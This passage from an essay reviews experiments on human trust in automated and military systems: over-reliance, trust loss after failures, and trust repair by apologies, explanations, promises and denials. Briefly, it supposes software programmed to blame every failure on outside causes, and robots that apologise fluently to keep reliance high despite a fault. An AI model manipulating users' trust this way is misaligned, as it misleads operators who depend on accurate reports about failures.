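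A good reputation can have a similar effect. Spain and Bliss gave people a simulated military target-detection task and described the same kind of aid as either a highly advanced expert system or a novice one. Old Dominion University's *Automation Trust Research Nets Winning Paper for Spain, Bliss* (2009) reports that people with the "expert" aid were likely to confirm targets that it had falsely identified. Bliss added that soldiers' trust often comes partly from what other users have told them. A vendor's enthusiastic briefing might therefore do harm, and so might a certificate that a program has passed its tests, if it gives no detail.

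Asking people to check the machine's work helps less than one would hope. In earlier studies with the same spacecraft simulation, between 20% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid after it had worked properly for some time. Up to half of those had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. In the 2010 experiment, 5 of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had also opened all the information they needed. Most of the five seem to have looked at the figures without really taking them in.

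Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Because of it, a log showing that an analyst opened the video before approving a target is not good evidence that she checked it. Users may also notice failures less reliably than the argument from speed requires.

### Students, aviators and soldiers

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and they had little to lose. In the first forecasting study, choosing the person over the model cost them about 40 cents on average. No experiment can ethically reproduce what a crew feels after its system has killed a friendly pilot, and the effect on trust might be much greater than any measured in a laboratory.

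That is not a reason to dismiss the results, though. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017), which included military participants in its comparison, describes most research on trust in automation as using specialised tasks and highly trained people. The Berlin students, for example, already knew their simulator well when they were introduced to the aid. But they lacked a soldier's experience of working under orders, in a unit with its own opinion of the equipment, on a system that may have failed before.

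Studies with service members are becoming more common. Researchers have collected data on trust in autonomous weapons at six events with soldiers, most of them infantry, including a table-top exercise for 13 people. The most useful recent experiment comes from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours.

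The aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications, all at once on a computer. They could hand any of these jobs to automation whenever they liked, and the computer suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 90% reliable in two of the four trials and 70% reliable in the other two. After each trial, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the automation.

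Neither the automation's reliability nor the aviators' stated trust in it predicted how much they used it. The type of task and the workload mattered more. The aviators handed over tracking and resource management much more often than the other two tasks, and they were more likely to accept the computer's suggestion when they felt busier. The more they used the automation, the better they scored, although they didn't feel that it made the work easier.

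The aviators did not use the worse automation less, which counts against the expectation that a fall in trust causes a fall in use. The lower reliability level gave them some reason to use it less. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier reviews put the point below which aids hinder rather than help at about 70% reliability, although those reviews averaged over very different tasks.

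But 17 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and each trial lasted only about five minutes. The researchers made the automation less reliable by having it respond more slowly and keep less closely to its targets, so the aviators may not have noticed much difference. The automation never made a sudden, alarming mistake, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary imperfection than about the kind of failure that ends a programme.

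*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that many later researchers have built on, concluded that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A failure is most likely to lead to disuse when operators see it clearly, could have avoided it themselves and have another way to do the work.

Long periods are the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. The Berlin students used their aid for about two hours, and participants in the other experiments used theirs for less, so the results cannot show whether a unit would stop using a system for a month or for five years. Testing people one at a time in a quiet room also leaves out colleagues' stories, new versions of the system and commanders' orders, any of which could shorten or prolong the period of disuse.

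## Experiments on rebuilding trust

Trust repair is anything that people or machines do to restore trust after a failure. It includes fixing the fault, but psychologists have mostly studied verbal responses. In a typical experiment, a robot makes a mistake and then apologises, explains, promises to do better or denies responsibility, and participants rate their trust in it again. The results are relevant to D, the months of adoption lost after a failure. If a good explanation could restore trust in an afternoon, a force would lose little by fielding a system early and explaining its failures as they happened.

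Verbal attempts to repair trust have very little effect on average. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared trying to repair trust with making no attempt. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood described the overall effect as "so small that it's not practically meaningful". The average covers many kinds of failure and repair, and some repairs worked much better than others.

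### Time and good performance

The simplest way to rebuild trust is for the system to work properly again. Models that treat trust as a running count predict that each success will restore a little trust, but people also regain some trust without seeing any new success.

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) describes two experiments with the same design, one with 64 civilians and one with 65 military personnel. Participants watched first-person videos of a search through two virtual buildings. In each building, a small drone flew ahead and reported on every floor whether it had detected danger. Its report was correct on the first floor. On the second, it reported that the way was clear, but the searcher then encountered a thief or a smoking bomb, neither of which did any harm. The drone then apologised to half of the participants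 and stayed silent for the rest. Participants rated their trust in the drone before the mistake, just after it, and again after the drone's advice for the third floor, before they knew whether that advice was right.

On a six-point scale, the civilians' average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73 and then rose to 3.29, regaining about a third of the loss. The military participants' trust fell from 4.19 to 2.71 and then rose to 3.43, regaining about half. Even civilians whose drone stayed silent regained 0.34 points, although since the mistake they had seen only a short walk on which nothing bad happened. Kox and colleagues suggest that people may treat every uneventful second as a positive sign.

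When trust returns only because nothing has gone wrong lately, it may help a unit get back to work, but the unit does not have a very good reason to trust the drone. Searching an empty corridor does not show that the drone can detect bombs. Trust will return in this way for a faulty system as well as for a repaired one, particularly when the dangerous situation is rare.

*REX* (2024) describes robots that could not do what the user had asked. Participants trusted a robot more, and were more satisfied with it, when it found a way round the problem and explained itself than when it did nothing. One participant called the robot's response a "smart and understandable reflex" and did not think of it as a failure. Much military software could do something similar, for example by handing a blurred image to an analyst instead of guessing.

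### Apologies

The civilians in the house search regained 0.80 points of trust when the machine apologized, and less than half as much when it stayed silent. The apology expressed regret and briefly explained that a camera had failed. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), an apology should work by encouraging forgiveness, though this seems odd for a machine that meant no harm.

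The apology had no reliable effect on the military participants. Some of them said afterwards that a soldier might well admit "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation", but would not usually say sorry. Kox and colleagues also suggest that an apology may draw attention to the mistake. The difference between the students and the military participants may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers ran the groups as separate experiments, and an effect that shows up clearly in only one of two small samples may still exist in both. Even so, the results are a good reason not to assume that a way of repairing trust that works on students will also work on soldiers.

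*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) used a real four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for 30 participants building a small wall and, in another task, went to count the bricks left in a store. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Some of that trust might have returned without the sad face and apology, as it did among the civilians whose drone stayed silent.

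Most of the recovery was in participants' ratings of the robot's interaction and communication. Their ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which is sensible, because an apology shows that a robot can communicate but not that it can count bricks. When a commander is deciding whether to use a system again, its competence is usually what matters.

### Explanations

An explanation of why a system failed should restore trust by informing people. Unlike an apology, it may also help an operator recognise the same circumstances next time.

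Trust recovered most completely in these experiments after an explanation. In Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, players who heard why the robot had refused to help regained nearly all of their lost trust, while those who heard only "I'm busy" regained about half.

However, this robot had refused for a good reason, not because it had malfunctioned, and the explanation cleared up a misunderstanding. Players who heard the explanation went on to rate the robot higher for integrity and for acting as part of the team than they had before the game. Explaining a real fault, such as a missile hitting the wrong aircraft, cannot have quite the same effect, because there is no good reason for the crew to learn about.

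The recovery also depends on the measure used. In the survey that players completed before and after the game, trust fell by 9% among those who got no explanation and by 8% among those who got one. These falls are almost the same size, so the survey is weak evidence that the explanation made a lasting difference. Webb and colleagues take the results as a sign that the explanation helped, because the first fall was statistically significant and the second was not, but the first only just passed the usual test.

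Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, studied how people respond to an unwelcome explanation. Forty-four students each carried out two simulated reconnaissance missions of about 12 minutes, following a partner who guided them around hidden explosives. The partner was a virtual soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the others. Partway through each mission, an explosive went off just ahead. The partner then explained on one mission that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive, and on the other that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

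After hearing about the weak sensor, students again believed that their partner meant well. Their average rating for this, which had fallen from 3.8 to 3.1 out of 5, returned to 3.8. Their belief in the partner's ability had fallen from 4.0 to 2.4 and recovered only to 3.0. After hearing about the quick route, which showed that the partner was willing to risk their lives to save time, students rated its ability at 2.8, and their belief that it meant well fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7.

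Philosophers and psychologists often separate trust in performance from moral trust in this way. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives the example of a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of civilians nearby. Higher accuracy would not reassure an officer who objected to that. If a system will weigh mission speed against its users' safety, its designers would do better to settle the priorities with those users before fielding it than to explain them after an explosion.

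Students reacted similarly to the human partner and the robot. But in the forecasting experiments described earlier, people were more forgiving of human mistakes than of a model's. The newer experiment had only 22 students for each kind of partner, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Designers may also choose explanations for their effect on trust, whether or not they are true. In an experiment by Bai and Chen, cited by Webb and colleagues, a robot strayed from the route its user wanted. Blaming something outside the robot repaired trust most, and admitting a problem with the robot's integrity repaired it least. A company that cared only about usage could therefore program its software to attribute every failure to an outside cause, such as the weather.

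### Promises and denials

A promise directs attention to future performance, and people can see whether the machine keeps it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes using a large language model to guide how robots respond to their own failures, reviews earlier experiments in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler kinds of repair. It is therefore risky to assure operators that an AI system will not repeat a mistake. Engineers can replace a broken wire and be fairly sure of the result, but a retrained model may make the old mistake again on a slightly different picture.

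Denial is almost always the least effective way to repair trust. In some of the experiments that *WSM-Aware HRI* reviews, it was worse than attempting no repair. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports that a robot's denials made people more uncomfortable than its apologies or offers of compensation did, whether the failure was of competence or integrity.

Few armed forces would program a machine to deny its mistakes, but officials can do it on the machine's behalf. The Navy did so in its first account of the USS John McCain collision, claiming that the ship's software had performed flawlessly. The experiments test only denials by the machine. Sailors might take a denial from their own service more seriously, and might hold it against the service for longer if it turned out to be wrong.

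### Warnings and training before the failure

The house-search experiment also tested whether warning people of uncertainty in advance limits the loss of trust after a mistake. Each participant met two drones. One announced that a floor was clear, and the other that it was clear "with 70% certainty". Before the mistake, civilians trusted the two about equally. Afterwards, they trusted the drone that had given percentages 0.43 points more, and most of this difference remained at the end. Military participants also trusted that drone slightly more overall, but the percentages did not reliably reduce their loss of trust after the mistake.

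An experiment on automated driving, which Kox and colleagues cite, measured what people did as well as what they thought. Drivers who could see how uncertain the car was spent more time on other tasks but took over the controls faster when they had to. They relied on the car more when it was safe and less when it was not, as people with calibrated trust should.

This kind of repair depends on testing more than any other. A drone can report 70% certainty whether or not it is right seven times in ten, and only a test against known answers will show whether it is right that often. An untested percentage could do harm, because operators may mistake a guess for a measurement.

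Training could serve the same purpose. Webb and Hunt propose "trust priming", which means teaching team members before a mission how a robot makes its decisions and where it is likely to fail. They leave open whether this should happen hours, days or weeks ahead. They also cite an experiment in which what people heard about a chatbot beforehand changed how trustworthy they found it, so a briefing could presumably prevent over-trust, or create it if it flatters the robot.

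The best experimental evidence for letting people see a system's limits probably still comes from the Berlin students, whose judgement improved after they saw their aid fail early.

### Letting users adjust the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey followed their work on algorithm aversion with *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), which tested a different remedy. Participants in forecasting tasks again chose between their own judgement and a model they knew to be imperfect. They were considerably more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts were better as a result. The size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control over the outcome but did not need much.

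Letting users adjust an aid's output slightly is an easy way to keep them using an imperfect aid, but it does not work for every system. An analyst can move a target from third to fifth place on a list, but an operator cannot adjust a missile launch by a few per cent. The nearest equivalent for a launch is a veto or a requirement for consent, such as the Weapon Safe control that engineers added to Patriot.

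The forecasting experiments tested whether people would use a flawed model when its errors could cost them at most a small bonus. They did not test whether a crew that had seen its system kill someone would use it again if they could override it. An override can also cause harm, because operators may use it to reject the warnings they most need.

### A second and a third failure

To study repeated failure, Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, had 240 participants work with a robot that made three mistakes, each followed by an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* describes a simulated warehouse that researchers use for such work. A robot picks up a box, and the participant compares its serial number with the one on a screen before letting it go to the truck, so mistakes are easy to see.

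After the robot's third mistake, no repair strategy had fully restored trust. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, restoring participants' belief in the robot's good intentions but not in its ability or integrity. Denials restored none of the three. More generally, *WSM-Aware HRI* describes words losing their effect as failures accumulate.

It is less certain that three failures do permanent damage. Webb and colleagues point out that the robot's mistakes may have come too quickly for trust to recover between them. A robot that keeps picking the wrong box also deserves a low rating for ability, so part of what looks like a failed repair is people judging the robot correctly. The Berlin students who had already seen one mistake lost less trust after the next. A second failure probably undoes most of what an apology achieved, but may do less damage to trust rebuilt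 over a long run of good performance.

How the machine responds still matters after several failures. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) found in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* that people consistently gave higher ratings to robots that showed some awareness of having failed, especially when the robot had dropped something or planned badly.

According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), Esterwood concluded from the three-strikes experiment that a robot should master a task before anyone tries to repair trust in it, because otherwise it may lose that trust for good. He also warned that a robot that has improved may never get the chance to show it. Robert expected that people might start to work around the robot, which is the kind of disuse that the argument from speed predicts, but their experiment did not measure this.

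### How much trust comes back

A rough way to compare the repairs is to divide the average rise in trust after each one by the average fall before it. The experiments used different scales and questions, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Experiment | What followed the failure | Share of lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|
| Kox and colleagues, 64 civilians | Apology for half, silence for half | 33% |
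| Kox and colleagues, 65 military personnel | Apology for half, silence for half | 49% |
| Naderi and colleagues, 30 people | Apology and sad face | 44% for delivery, 38% for counting |
| Kox and colleagues, 44 students | "Weak sensor" explanation | 38% for ability, 100% for good intentions |
| Kox and colleagues, 44 students | "Quickest route" explanation | 22% for ability, none for good intentions |
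| Webb and colleagues, 19 players | "I'm busy", then normal work | 51% |
| Webb and colleagues, 19 players | Reason for refusal, then normal work | 98% |

When a machine had actually made a mistake, people regained between a fifth and a half of their lost trust in its overall performance or ability. Trust recovered fully or almost fully only where the explanation showed that the machine's action was well intended. No experiment in the table continued until trust stopped rising, so these figures measure only the recovery by the end of the session. They do not show where trust would have settled or give a reliable number of successes needed for full recovery.

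The results also conflict, partly because the experiments differ in many ways at once. Kox and colleagues note that some researchers found that denials work better after failures of integrity and apologies after failures of ability, while others found the opposite. *Would You Trust Me Now?* reports that people who are generally trusting respond better to apologies. Zhang and Kyong Lee (2025) compared participants in the United States and South Korea because they suspected that culture also helped explain the conflict.

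Timing may matter too. Webb and Hunt conclude from an earlier review that apologies work better soon after a failure. But in a simulated evacuation run by Robinette and others, people were more likely to follow a robot that tried to win back their trust during the emergency than one that did so after its earlier mistake. If that applies to soldiers, the best time to tell a crew about a repair may be just before the crew uses the system again.

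### Whether people use the system again

Most of these experiments recorded only what people said about their trust. In the firefighting game, players had to call the robot to put out certain fires, whether or not they trusted it. The military personnel in the house search watched videos and could not reject the drone's advice.

There is little evidence on how verbal attempts to repair trust affect behaviour, and it is not encouraging. In an earlier game with an advising robot, an expression of regret helped players' stated trust recover but did not measurably change how willing they said they were to follow the next piece of advice. That result is consistent with the findings on Army aviators described above, whose use of automation did not follow their trust in it. Naderi and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance by having participants choose whether to give the robot another task,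 but only within a single session.

Conversely, a unit that has no alternative may go back to using a system long before it trusts it again, as the firefighters did. D would then be short even though a survey still showed a serious loss of trust. None of these experiments let people abandon a system for good and then tracked whether they returned to it.

### Aiming for enough trust

If full recovery is rare, it may be the wrong goal. Webb and Hunt propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task. They divide trust into beliefs about a robot's capability, predictability and integrity, and argue that the amount a team needs changes during a mission. A team needs much more trust in a drone that flies close to civilians than in a slow rover that maps an empty building.

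When trust falls short of what the task needs, the team can try to repair it or give people more control so that the task requires less trust. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission on when people should take more control. For instance, a person would take over the steering if an unreliable drone approached civilians. When trust is too high for what the robot can do, the team should reduce it, for example with a timely warning about the robot's limits.

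This makes the effect of a failure less all-or-nothing, which fits several of the military cases. After the first Patriot shootdown, units kept the system but added a step before firing, so keeping the battery in service required less trust. The commander who kept SWORDS behind sandbags and asked for more of the robots may have done something similar. In the inequality, D could be short for limited use even when it is very long for full use.

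Nobody has yet tested Webb and Hunt's framework as a whole, and one of their experiments suggests it could be hard to apply. Twenty-two people searched a large test area with two rovers, and the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. Afterwards, one participant described trust as having no intermediate level to aim for: "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust."

### Repairing trust in a system that still has the fault

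The most serious objection to trust repair is that it can succeed when it should not. In the simulated reconnaissance missions, the partner's explanation was that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. It did not mention any repair, and the mission continued over ground that might contain more explosives. Taken literally, this was a reason to trust the partner less, yet students' ratings of its ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0. (No group went without an explanation, so some of the rise might have happened anyway.)

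Kox and colleagues acknowledge that people may come to trust a machine because of human qualities they see in it, rather than its performance, and then rely on it when they should not. If a machine apologises fluently after every error, people could keep using it through a long series of failures, and usage figures would stay high despite its poor performance.

The proposal for sufficient trust reduces this danger but does not remove it. Webb and Hunt would like robots to estimate their users' trust from behaviour during a mission. A robot would treat closer monitoring, more overrides and fewer delegated tasks as signs of falling trust, and could then try to repair it. But an operator is right to check a faulty robot more closely, and if the robot reassures her, she may stop making the checks that were keeping people safe.

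Whether to repair or reduce an operator's trust depends on how reliable the robot is at that moment. The team needs test results to know this, because it can't be inferred from the operator's behaviour or the robot's estimate of her trust. Suppose a mission needs operators to accept a system's labels nine times in ten, but they accept fewer, and the system is right only seven times in ten. The operators trust the system too little for the mission, but may already trust it more than its accuracy justifies. An apology can't solve this, so the team has to improve the system, check more of its labels or give it an easier job.

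### From minutes to years

The house-search videos lasted about five minutes in total, the reconnaissance missions 12 minutes each, and the firefighting game 20 minutes. After a serious accident, by contrast, an armed force may stop using the system for months while investigators look for the cause. Nearly fourteen years after the Patriot shootdowns, the Air Force still restricted when batteries could fire.

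It is hard to know whether this difference makes trust easier or harder to rebuild in the field. People there have more time to calm down and see the system work, and engineers have time to fix it, which they never do in these experiments. But the experiments' participants faced only a harmless bomb or a wrong box, and they had no commander who would have to answer for the next mistake.

After a failure, a force could fix the fault, test the system again and show operators the results. None of these experiments includes this kind of repair, which matters a great deal to the argument about testing. They usually compare apologies, denials, explanations and promises, none of which has to include evidence that the fault is gone. The closest example is in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, where a robot's message says that a smudge on its cameras caused a wrong delivery and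 that a member of staff has cleaned the lens, but the user has no evidence of this beyond the message.

Two things suggest that test results would work better than that. Webb and Hunt list certification by a trusted third party among the influences on people's first impressions of a robot, and Air Force crews already expect their service's testers to find and fix faults before an aircraft flies again. But a test result might restore as much confidence when a fix has failed as when it has worked, especially if operators see only the word "passed".

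A useful experiment would let a system fail, then repair it for half of the participants and leave it faulty for the rest. Some people in each half would be told only that engineers had fixed it, while others would see accurate results from a new test or watch the test themselves. Researchers would then record how often people followed the system's advice over several weeks. If showing test results is a good way to rebuild trust, people who see them should return to the repaired system but stay wary of the faulty one.
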